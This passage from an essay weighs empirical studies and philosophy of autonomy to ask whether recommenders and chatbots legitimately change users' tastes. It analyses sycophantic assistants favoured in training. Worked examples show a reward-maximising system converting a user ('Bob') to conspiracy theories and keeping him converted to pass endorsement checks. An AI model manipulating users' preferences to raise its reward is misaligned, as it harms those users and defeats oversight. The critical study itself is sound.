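The closest evidence comes from a study of electronic music. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't particularly know or like the genre. The researchers only tracked their listening for the first four weeks. For the next four, everyone received a mix to listen to each weekday, with half getting a wide range of electronic music and half a narrow one. Participants answered the last questionnaire after four more weeks without recommendations, so this small study has a follow-up that the trials of repeated chatbot use lack.

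Porcaro and colleagues report that diverse recommendations made people more open to electronic music and more curious about it, and that listening weakened their existing associations with the genre, including favourable ones. This resembles what happened to Finley, who had no view of jazz until a recommender began suggesting it. But both groups received recommendations, so the study only compares more varied recommendations with less varied ones. Greater openness to a genre also doesn't show that anyone had learned to hear more in it. And the researchers built the mixes to differ in variety, so no system was choosing songs to keep people listening.

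Studies of video recommenders are far larger, and mostly measure what people watch. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of the rest. This kind of experiment can measure how much displaying titles more prominently affects what people watch. To learn whether the five weeks had changed anyone's taste, Netflix would have to show all eight groups the same screen again and see whether they still chose differently.

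Even a change that outlasts the experiment may not be a change in taste, as an experiment on a short-video platform shows. To get people to go to bed, the platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that users who received the campaign watched 14.75% more late at night than users who didn't, and 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

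Luo and colleagues think that many people already had a taste for celebrity videos rather than acquiring it from the campaign. The recommender had underestimated their interest, so it rarely showed them such videos and collected little data that could correct the estimate. During the campaign, people watched the celebrity videos, and the recommender updated its estimate and went on showing related videos afterwards. On this account, the lasting change was in the recommender's estimate of its users. The platform's records fit this account well, though it would be hard to rule out that watching the videos also made some viewers fonder of celebrities.

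Experiments on AI writing show which prose readers prefer, but they don't show that AI changed those preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI imitations of 30 authors with imitations by expert human writers. Readers preferred the AI's style for all but one of the authors. The rate at which they preferred it ranged from 98% for Roxane Gay to 18% for Tony Tulathimutte, the exception. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers strongly preferred human writing when the AI worked from a prompt with examples, but preferred the AI after it was trained further on the authors' books. Their preference reversed because the AI's prose had changed, so the system raised its score by writing better.

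When the writers who took part learned that they had preferred AI prose, many began to say that the worth of writing lay more in the process and intention behind it than in how the result reads. If they meant it, the AI system had prompted a change in their standards that disfavored its own prose. The evidence comes from interviews held immediately afterwards, so some of what they said may have been wounded pride.

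People show a similar attachment to human makers when they judge pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, and named a favourite. People tended to believe that their favourite was human-made, whether or not it was. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those most favourable to it. These results describe how people judge pictures when they don't know the maker. The test was run only once, so it can't show whether years of AI pictures have changed what anyone finds beautiful.

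### Did training reward the change?

The claim about reward began with simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. Some preferences are easier to serve than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving users towards those. The recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement made its simulated users' preferences converge. One trained to maximise immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. Simulated users who received random items drifted in the opposite direction.

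To say how far a recommender had pushed its users, the researchers compared two valuations of the same items:

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ^safe]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜ^safe is the preferences they would have had under some trusted alternative, such as random recommendations. E is the average over possible outcomes. If a listener now values a song at 9 but would have valued it at 4 under the trusted alternative, the song adds 5 to D. On a measure that penalises departures from the trusted alternative, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one.

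This shows that training can find a weakness in users if they have one, but the users were modeled with equations that assumed the weakness. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. The 2024 work with Bob extended the argument to chatbots trained on ratings, again through analysis rather than observing changes in people.

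Later human trials show that certain chatbot behaviour can change what people say they want. But researchers produced that behaviour themselves, by adjusting the model's internal activity or by writing instructions, so user rewards did not shape the differences between versions. In the sleep campaign, a working recommender did learn from people's reactions and increased their viewing, but the best explanation is that it found tastes they already had.

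An argument with some evidence behind it connects the two. Kirk and colleagues note that companies usually train chatbots on people's preferences in single conversations, where a warm model has its 11-point lead. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They chose it because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, and it did no better on useful advice. Training on choices like these would favour warmth and flattery. Among the 100 models that Kirk and colleagues tested, warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025, although companies may also have made them warmer on purpose.

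Even if that argument is right, it supports a weaker claim than the one about reward. A company that trains on first impressions rewards a model for being pleasant right away. If the model also leaves people wanting AI companionship a month later, that is a side effect, because the score doesn't reflect what they want later. It would if the company trained on return visits over several months. Training on ratings over the same period would instead reduce the reward for warmth, because the warm model had lost most of its lead by the twentieth session.

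In a direct test, researchers would train a copy of a chatbot on months of its users' reactions, then randomly assign new people to the original or the copy for long enough to see whether the copy changed their preferences more. Outside researchers would struggle to run this test because they would need the company's training methods and its records of how people behave. Bengio and colleagues list limited access to such records among the main obstacles to studying these effects.

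## Is a change in taste acceptable if the person endorses it?

A trial can show that a month with a chatbot left people wanting more AI company, but not whether anyone wronged them by causing the change. An obvious next step is to ask them whether they are glad of it. If someone thinks it over and says yes, it is hard for anyone else to object on their behalf.

The test of reflective endorsement accepts a change in taste if the person approves of it on reflection. This test is attractive because nobody else has to decide whether jazz is worth loving. But a person can give this approval at different times, and with more or less knowledge of what happened. Daniel studied jazz, Elsa's cult drugged her into loving it, and Finley watched whatever a recommender put on. Whether each of them endorses the result depends a good deal on when and how we ask.

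### Wanting to want

The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drink or a nap, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

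Harry Frankfurt describes three drug addicts, all of whom crave the drug and take it. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain, but fails. Another is happy with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Only the first takes the drug against a desire he has made his own. Someone with a guilty pleasure is in a position similar to the first addict's, though with less at stake.

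Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, both men wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from interference. Others may feel less bound to honour a choice that goes against a person's own better judgement, but they don't have that excuse when the choice fits values the person knowingly holds.

Frankfurt's theory is about freedom of the will and has to be stretched somewhat to cover tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that "identifying" with a desire can mean either merely admitting that one has it or approving of it. An addict can admit to a craving he hates, so admitting is too weak a test. Requiring approval is too strict, since most people have traits that are plainly their own but that they don't much like. Many tastes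 fall in between. Hardly anyone has a considered view about their own liking for strawberry jam, but that doesn't make the liking illegitimate.

One can also ask why a person's reflective judgment should take priority. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that many fields define a person's true preferences as those they would have with full information, no pressure and plenty of time to think. But choosing those conditions already expresses a preference about preferences (a meta-preference), and some people feel that their real wishes come out in emotional moments. A woman who adores a song on the dance floor at midnight and finds it embarrassing at breakfast could reasonably treat her midnight reaction as her real taste. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order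 preference.

### Four versions of the test

Writers who appeal to endorsement have at least four different things in mind:

- Approval beforehand: the person approves of the change before it begins.
- Approval afterwards: the person approves of the new taste once they have it.
- Informed approval: the person approves, or at least doesn't object, knowing how the taste was produced. The philosopher John Christman has defended versions of this since 1991.
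- Independent approval: the person approves using powers of judgement that the influence did not itself shape. This is a strict reading of what Dworkin called procedural independence.

| | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Of the attempt, though not yet of the taste | No | Nobody asked |
| Approval afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed approval | Yes | No, if the drugs or the cult's pressure impaired her reflection | Probably |
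| Independent approval | Mostly, though the music has trained his ear | No | Probably, if the videos changed little else |

Some of these entries are guesses, since the three stories leave out details that would matter.

### Asking first

The advantage of asking for approval beforehand is that the influence hasn't yet affected the answer. Surgeons ask for consent before the operation for much the same reason.

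People can't appreciate some tastes until they have them. Before his weeks of listening, Daniel didn't know what he would be approving of. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) contains an extreme case, in which someone has a single chance to become a vampire. Her friends, who have already become vampires, say that it is marvellous and that no human could understand what it is like. She can't judge the life from outside, and the change would also alter what she cares about. If legitimacy required her to understand the value of the new preferences themselves and approve of them beforehand, she could never legitimately acquire any that were really new to her.

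A defender can reply that people need only approve of the process. Daniel could say he would like to hear what his friend hears and is willing to be bored for a month to find out. This reply works well for him and for anyone who takes a music class hoping to be changed by it.

But a person can approve of almost any process. Suppose Elsa had instead read a full account of the cult's methods, taken legal advice, and asked the cult to make her love jazz by whatever means it has. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, accepts this kind of case. He says that however strange the process, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, and that for her the method is an expression of self-government. That seems right to me about small things. If a man who dislikes mushrooms took a harmless pill to enjoy them, few people would think anyone had wronged him.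 I am less comfortable with this view when the process would also remove the person's ability to regret it.

Finley's case raises a different problem, because nobody asked Finley's permission. But nobody asks permission before playing a record in a café either. If every change in taste needed approval beforehand, all lucky discoveries would be illegitimate, and so would most of what happens in a school. One could limit the requirement to systems that set out to change people. A music service might then offer a "surprise me" setting, and Finley might switch it on. That would show that Finley welcomed some surprises, but not whether these included several weeks of almost nothing but jazz.

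### Asking afterwards

Daniel is better placed to judge jazz after his weeks of listening than he was before, but Elsa and the vampires would approve of their own changes just as sincerely. The vampires' approval would be good evidence if it came from learning what their new life offers. But they would express the same approval if the change had simply disposed them to approve, so their approval alone doesn't show which happened.

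Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change in their taste is useful, because regret is a serious reason to think something went wrong. Manipulation may tend to leave people resentful once they get away from it, and some people do leave cults and come to hate what happened to them. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less, and any of them who noticed the pattern might well wish it would stop. But approval counts for little until we know whether the influence also produced it, since a skilful manipulator would leave fewer people with regrets than a clumsy one.

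### An endorsement constraint for AI

The same weakness appears in a recent proposal for AI systems. Kanwal and Tran argue that judging a system by the wishes people express along the way can mislead, because people sometimes regret what pleased them at the time and are later glad of what felt costly. They therefore propose that a system may follow a plan only if

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

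Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person with those preferences is with what happened. D_refl is high if they would have preferred a readily available alternative. The designer chooses ε_refl, the most dissatisfaction to allow.

The final-reward objective, which scores every step by the mind the person ends up with, relies on the same judge. But Kanwal and Tran have the system maximise an estimate of the person's well-being and use endorsement only as a pass mark, so the system gains nothing by raising approval above that mark. This weakens the incentive to change the judge, but the incentive returns whenever a plan with a high well-being estimate would otherwise fail.

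Bob's example shows how this works. As before, he scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100 in his original state. Once he is converted, those scores become −100 and 100, and he reverts when the system stops. Regret here is the gap between how Bob, in his final state, scores what happened and how he scores the best alternative. Suppose the designer allows up to 50 points of regret.

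| Over three steps, the system | Bob at the end | His score for what happened | His score for the best alternative | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves him alone | Original | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| shows the theories twice, then stops | Original | −190 | 30 | 220 |
| shows the theories three times | Converted | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The system fails the endorsement test if it converts Bob and then lets him recover, but passes if it keeps converting him, because by the end he no longer objects. If it also estimates his well-being by adding up his reactions as they occur, it will choose full conversion, as it would under the real-time reward objective.

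Kanwal and Tran reply that endorsement is only one of several constraints. Others limit how far and how fast a person's preferences may move, or forbid making the person's factual errors worse, and either kind might protect Bob. Kanwal and Tran also mention asking for endorsement over a period rather than at a single moment, but this helps only if the period starts before the conversion. Once converted, Bob approves at every step for as long as the material keeps coming, so asking him repeatedly adds no new evidence.

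### Knowing how it was done

Christman's response to manipulation was to look at how a desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. Put roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. they didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains this lack of resistance; and
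3. the reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Daniel passes easily, because he watched the process happen and kept going. Elsa may not have resisted either, but if the drugs and coercion stopped her thinking clearly, her failure to resist doesn't count. Finley paid no attention to the process, so the verdict depends on how Finley would have reacted on noticing it. I suspect Finley wouldn't have minded.

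We can do little more than guess whether Finley would have resisted the change. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, concedes that hypothetical tests of this sort are notoriously problematic, since irrelevant accidents can affect what would have happened. Finley might have resisted only after an argument with a parent about screen time. It is also hard to learn how one's taste arose. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman takes up the worry that accounts like his demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Some of what Finley would need to know is in the recommender's records, and the company may never have worked out which video changed Finley's taste.

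Christman also mentions that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used on him, which makes it unclear whether he endorses the change. Finley could likewise be grateful for jazz but furious to learn that the platform chose each video to keep people watching. I think these reactions answer different questions. Gratitude for the music bears on whether Finley should go on treating the taste as their own, while anger at the method bears on whether the platform behaved acceptably. Someone judging a teacher or a recommender needs the second answer, but asking people only "Are you glad you like jazz?" will give them the first.

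The hardest case for informed approval is a person who still approves after learning how they were influenced. Elsa could read the cult's whole manual and be moved by how much effort everyone put into her. Christman raises this objection to a similar theory by Robert Young, noting that strong enough conditioning could also determine how a person responds to learning its source. Christman's second and third conditions are meant to rule out reflection that has itself been conditioned in this way.

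Christman later required more. In his 2009 book, as quoted in *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012), he imagines the person reflecting at length, in a variety of conditions, on the trait and its history. They don't have to approve of the trait, but they must not be alienated from it, which would mean feeling and judging that it can't be part of any acceptable story of their life. This test handles the strawberry jam example well. For Elsa, it would mean asking her again after six months away from the cult, off the drugs, among friends who find jazz tedious. If she still saw her love of jazz as her own, it would be hard to tell her that she was wrong, although we could still condemn the cult.

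Quante thinks the new condition may be too weak, because on the most charitable reading only deep alienation counts, so a person with milder but persistent doubts about a trait would still meet it. He prefers to treat people as autonomous by default until someone raises a specific challenge. This approach suits tastes fairly well, since people don't have to explain how they acquired their ordinary tastes, but Elsa's course of psychoactive drugs is a good reason to look into her fondness for jazz.

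### Judging with something the influence left alone

A person's endorsement of a change in taste doesn't show that the change is acceptable if the influence that changed the taste also distorted the person's judgment. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that people who identify with their motives are autonomous only if that identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his explanation that the influences on the identification must not make it "in some way alien to the individual". Elsa's approval of the cult fails this test, because the cult shaped the values she uses to judge it.

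Critics of Frankfurt and Dworkin had made a similar complaint about higher-order desires in general. If an influence can change what a person wants, it can also change what they want to want. One could then ask whether the person approves of their approval, and so on without end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt replied that the series can stop when someone commits to a desire without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. This is a sensible account of how people make up their minds, but it doesn't help with Elsa's case because her cult is good at removing people's reservations.

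In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele used an example of two philosophers to question whether endorsement is enough. Ann works extraordinarily hard because over the years she has come to value her work above nearly everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so without her knowledge he has brainwashers remove her competing values and install a copy of Ann's. When Beth reflects on her new values, she finds them entirely satisfactory, as Ann does. The two women are now psychologically alike in the relevant respects, so anyone who judges autonomy only by present desires and approval has to say the same about both, which most readers don't want to do. Mele thinks the difference is that the brainwashing bypassed Beth's own capacities for controlling her mental life.

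In Alfred Mele's example, a dean has Beth secretly brainwashed so that she becomes as devoted to philosophy as her colleague Ann. Frankfurt accepted the unwelcome conclusion that a person's desires are her own if she identifies with them, wherever they came from. He has a point, since Ann didn't choose her genes or her parents either, and it would be insulting to tell Beth in ten years' time that her life's work wasn't really hers. But his reply is only about whether Beth's desires are her own, and it doesn't excuse the dean for implanting them.

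A jazz lover made in Daniel's way and one made in Elsa's could approve equally warmly of what happened to them. So whether an endorsement counts must depend on how it came about. This threatens the whole idea, since endorsement was supposed to tell us which histories were legitimate, and it now seems that we must know that already. Defenders can answer that they don't need a full theory of legitimacy, only a short list of things that obviously spoil reflection, such as drugs, exhaustion, deception and having no way to leave. Once we have ruled those out, the person's own verdict can settle the many cases that remain. I find this persuasive when the influence comes from other people, who mostly use familiar methods, but less reassuring when it comes from a system that might find a method nobody had thought to list.

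Vice doubts that even a good list would be enough. She argues that someone can meet Dworkin's conditions and still clearly not be in charge of his own life. Her example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. His character was shaped by the social forms he lived by, not by brainwashing, and they also shaped the judgement he would need to question them.

Tastes are a harder case because cultivating them also changes the person's ability to judge. Daniel hears more in a jazz solo than he used to because he spent weeks listening. If he may judge jazz only with faculties that jazz did not train, he has to rely on the untrained hearing he had when it put him to sleep. Requiring strict independence would therefore disqualify the people best able to hear what is in the music.

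The sensible fix is to have the person judge the new taste by things the system hasn't influenced. Daniel still has his memory, his other interests, his idea of how he wants to spend an evening and his friends who dislike jazz, and he can ask whether the new taste fits in with them. A system that recommended only jazz would have left most of these unaffected, but an assistant that chose someone's music, drafted their letters and talked through their worries every night for years would leave much less for them to judge by.

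### Judges who know both pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, that is the more desirable pleasure. This test relies on approval after the experience, but from many people instead of one.

Mill required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, not just to have tried both. Learning one pleasure can destroy the capacity for another, as Hume noticed with paintings. A wine student may remember liking the cheap red she drank at university but be unable to like it now. Her preference for better wine is sincere, but she no longer meets Mill's condition.

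Mill describes the opposite change, in which people who lack the time or opportunity to use their intellectual tastes tend to lose them, and then turn to lower pleasures because those are the only ones they can still enjoy. He therefore discounts their preference, and by the same rule he ought to discount the wine student's preference too.

Mill's best reply is that some people keep both tastes. Listeners who love Bartók's quartets and still enjoy simple pop songs are much better judges than either the snob or the newcomer. But they are a selected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people take up the quartets. Seventy give up, and 30 come to love them without losing their taste for pop. Of those 30, 28 prefer the quartets. Mill's panel is nearly unanimous, yet only 28 of the original 100 ended up preferring Bartók. Mill could fairly say that he was comparing the pleasures, not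 promising anyone that they would acquire the taste. But a woman deciding whether to try the quartets needs to know both figures, 28 of 30 and 28 of 100, and a service that quoted only the first would mislead her.

Elsa's fellow cult members have also lived both with and without jazz, and they all prefer life with it. Mill could widen the panel to include people who came to jazz in other ways and people who have left the cult. We could learn something about jazz from their verdict, but not whether the cult had treated Elsa properly, since Daniel's friend could love the same records.

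### Sour grapes

In the cases so far, the influence has added something to a person's life, but people can also stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox's opinion comes from being unable to reach the grapes, so it isn't evidence of how they taste. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) defines adaptive preference formation as the unconscious altering of preferences in light of the options available.

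A music service could shape a listener's tastes just by leaving things out. If it never offers her opera, she may come to feel that she doesn't care for opera, and she will say she endorses her tastes if asked.

Elster objected to the fox's way of adjusting to circumstances but not to what he called character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit what is possible. He suggested that sour grapes tends to go further than it needs to and usually works by devaluing what is out of reach, while planning more often means learning to value what is within reach. He also said that meta-preferences shape the planner's wants, while mere drives shape the fox's.

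If that last idea were right, endorsement would be what separates cultivating taste from manipulating it. Colburn tests the idea with a case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly dislikes washing the dishes, but she also strongly wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. On Frankfurt's account, the wish to be obedient is truly her own and the dislike is not. Friedman thinks this is backwards, and that the woman might be more autonomous if she listened to her dislike. Her upbringing shaped her considered approval more thoroughly than it shaped that dislike.

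Colburn concludes that the fault in sour grapes is covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of the true explanation for the preference. The fox couldn't keep calling the grapes sour if he clearly saw that he did so only because he couldn't reach them. But someone who deliberately changes her own preferences can know exactly why they changed and still keep them.

Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement separates the good ones from the bad. This view is quite plausible. Suppose a keen surfer moves inland for work, takes up fishing, and ten years later loves it. He knows he would never have started if there had been a beach, but it would be absurd to tell him that his love of fishing doesn't count.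 Everyone's tastes depend on what was available to them.

Endorsement gives the right answer for the surfer and the fox. The surfer would accept an explanation of why he likes fishing, while the fox, told why he stopped wanting the grapes, might try to reach them again. Friedman's wife is still a problem, because she could hear the whole story of her upbringing and be grateful for it. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, replies that accounts like his own set stringent conditions on reflection, and that it is unclear whether victims of oppression meet them. That may be true of her. The listener who never hears opera is harder to place. Nothing stops her from reflecting, but she has very little to reflect on, and she would have to hear some opera to know what she missed, not just be told that the service left it out.

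### Which self should judge?

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein brought these questions to public policy in *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019). Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had defended nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, provided that they make people better off "as judged by themselves". They meant this condition to keep officials from imposing their own tastes. Paul and Sunstein point out that the standard gives no clear answer when an intervention changes what people value, because a person may reject the result beforehand but welcome it afterward, and both judgments are the person's own.

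A defender of the standard could apply it only where the person's earlier and later selves agree. The man who hates being addicted and will be glad to have stopped is an easy case, as is a guest who, drunk or sober, would rather not have been plied with drinks. This cautious rule leaves out most of the cases people argue about, including Daniel's. His earlier self expected weeks of boredom, though he was willing to be proved wrong.

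Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise. A person whose values will change should treat her past, present and future selves a little like members of a group, and choose the option with the best weighted average of their valuations:

V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_nU_n

Each U is the value one self assigns to the whole course of life, and each w is the weight given to that self. The weights can differ. A past self who made sacrifices for the present one may deserve some weight, and a future self who shares little with the person now choosing may deserve less. This avoids leaving the decision to the self who exists at the end. It requires comparing one self's scores with another's, which Pettigrew defends at length and which was already a problem when adding up Bob's reactions.

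Pettigrew is writing about people who choose for themselves. It is instructive to see what happens if a system borrows the method for Bob. Suppose we count only the selves who would exist on each path. If the system leaves him alone for three steps, there is only original Bob, who gives it 30. If it shows him the theories throughout, original and converted Bob give it −300 and 300. With a weight of w on original Bob and 1 − w on converted Bob, conversion scores

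−300w + 300(1 − w) = 300 − 600w

which is more than 30 whenever w is below 0.45. Original Bob is present for one of the three steps and converted Bob for two. If each step gets an equal say, w is one third and conversion wins by 100 to 30, exactly as it did when the system added up his reactions.

The verdict therefore depends on how much weight each self gets. To protect Bob, we would have to give his original self at least 45% of the weight, and the same rule would forbid playing Bartók to the pop listener, whose scores match Bob's. We could reasonably give less weight to a later self produced by manipulation, but we would first have to decide whether there was manipulation. A person choosing for herself has less need of this safeguard, because she isn't usually trying to create a later self who will approve of her choice, while a system scored by later selves might be.

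In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would rather not rely on the person's endorsement. They argue that because people's preferences change and depend on context, an assistant with a wide range of tasks should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. On this view, whether a music tutor may push a reluctant pupil towards Bartók depends on what pupils, parents and musicians think a tutor may do. Experience has shaped their tastes too, but most of them won't have spent the past month being taught by the tutor they are judging.

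## Does it matter whether the change can be undone?

A change in taste passes the test of reversibility if the person can stop it while it is happening or undo it later. When they can, it matters less whether their earlier or later self should judge the change. Finley could give up jazz if taking it up turned out to be a mistake, so nobody would have to decide in advance whether it was.

Being able to undo a change could mean any of three abilities. The first is being able to leave partway through, which is part of what Ammann calls course-correction, the ability to slow, stop or redirect the process. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she counts a change as illegitimate if something seriously impedes a person's ability to direct it and course-correct. Daniel could have stopped going to jazz concerts in any week, but Elsa's cult made it much harder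 for her to stop.

A person may also be able to return to their old taste afterwards. Someone who has got used to salty soup can usually do this by eating less salt for a few months.

A person may also remain able to criticize the new taste. The wine student no longer enjoys cheap red, but she can still find a celebrated bottle dull or decide that the hobby costs too much.

Being able to leave protects people much less when they are losing the ability to judge. In one thought experiment, Gandhi gets a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He can stop after any pill, but each one leaves him less inclined to refuse the next. Finley could likewise have closed the app on any evening, but that was little protection if each video made the next harder to resist.

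### A taste that ran on batteries

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes implanted in his brain in 2006, at age 59. For decades he had liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones, though music never mattered much to him. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years, without ever tiring of them. But whenever the stimulators ran down, he ignored Johnny Cash and played his old favourites, apparently without noticing the change.

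This is a single case, and Mantione and colleagues also consider whether the man's new confidence drew him to songs that made him feel like the hero of a film. Nobody manipulated him, since the new taste was a side effect of a treatment he had agreed to. If a record company had secretly caused the same change, his old taste would still have come back as soon as the batteries failed, but hardly anyone would call the change cultivation.

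One could object that the patient didn't control the return of his old taste, which came back when a battery failed. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, distinguishes a temporary change from one that is reversible in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning that the person has some control over when it ends. A cold is temporary, but nobody can choose the day it goes away. If the patient had switched the stimulators off to get rid of his taste for Johnny Cash, he would presumably have lost the relief from his disorder too. Leaving a cult can similarly mean losing one's friends.

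Suppose the record company had given him a separate switch for Johnny Cash. He would have had no reason to turn it off, because he loved the music while the current was on. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, is in a similar position. He recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, but Carroll and colleagues show that a system adding up his reactions over a long enough plan will never leave him alone. With the scores used earlier, pausing for one step and then converting him again would lose the system 400 points, because it would get −100 twice instead of 100 twice.

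A designer could force the system to pause, but the pauses would have to be frequent. If every fifth step were a pause, the system would earn 100 points per cycle by converting Bob again each time, and only 50 by leaving him alone. If every fourth step were a pause, it would earn 0 by converting him and 40 by leaving him alone, so it would do better to leave him alone. Being able to change back protects Bob only if somebody uses that option, and once converted he doesn't want to.

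### Lessons that last

Some changes that almost everyone welcomes also fail the test. A literate adult can't look at a shop sign and see only shapes. A musician who has learned to hear when a choir is flat can't stop hearing it at her daughter's school concert. Many children also can't quit partway through learning to read, because school is compulsory. Learning to read fails two versions of the test, although nobody thinks schools should make literacy removable. It passes the third, because reading gives a child access to people who disagree with her teachers.

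A musician who can no longer enjoy the school choir has lost something she would want back. A defender might rightly say that a child who learns to read has no such loss.

Permanence can also help make a change good. Pugh points out that a permanent benefit is better than an equally large temporary one that needs continual upkeep. A love of poetry that vanished whenever a pupil missed a term would be easier to undo, but it would be worth less to her.

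### When the exposure stops

Some tastes fade when people stop indulging them. In *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986), adults on low-sodium diets salted cream soup to their liking at intervals over a year. The concentration they preferred fell from 0.72% at the start to 0.33% by week 24. *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982) reports that young adults eating less sodium came to prefer less salt in soup and crackers over five months, while a control group did not. Crackers also began to taste saltier to the young adults eating less sodium. How much people like salty food seems to depend a good deal on how much salt they currently eat.

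Sweetness is different. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* reports that adults who cut down on sweet foods for three to six months did not come to prefer less sweetness. A taste for sugar may be hard to lose, or adults' diets may have little effect on how much sweetness they like.

Tastes acquired in childhood may last longer, but the evidence is weak. The US National Institutes of Health describes a study in which babies who had eaten starchy, salty foods consumed 55% more salt in a preference test than babies who hadn't. They were also more likely to eat plain salt at preschool age. Their families may have kept serving salty food, though, so the later difference could reflect what they were still eating.

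*A longitudinal intervention to improve young children's liking and consumption* followed children who had repeatedly tasted jicama, a crisp root vegetable, in a classroom programme. At a later follow-up, the share who called it "yummy" had risen by 22.7% from the start, compared with 11.7% in a control group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

This sort of test is harder to run on music, because people who love a kind of music keep playing it. Mantione and colleagues cite research showing that musical preferences usually form in late adolescence and early adulthood and tend to last for life. We can't tell from this whether the taste would last without decades of replaying the same records.

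The best evidence about turning an algorithm off concerns political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect.

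Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of the asymmetry to the algorithm having led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed after the algorithm was switched off. But the people who switched it off and the people who had just switched it on were different groups, so the experiment doesn't show that a seven-week shift would have lasted.

The same thing could easily happen with tastes. If Finley deleted the app, he or she would still hear jazz through the jazz channels, the concert tickets and the friends met at concerts. Any interest becomes part of a person's life in much the same way, so this isn't sinister. But it means that removing the source of an influence doesn't necessarily undo its effects.

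A reversible change can also become permanent over time. Pugh discusses patients with movement disorders who kept some of the benefits of brain stimulation after it stopped. They had received it for more than four and a half years, and an earlier study had found no similar persistence after six months. Pugh isn't troubled by this, because the patients had years to stop and the lasting effect was a benefit. Someone whose compulsive habit took years to become permanent would also have plenty of time to stop, but might spend those years enjoying it.

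### Crossing a bridge without stopping

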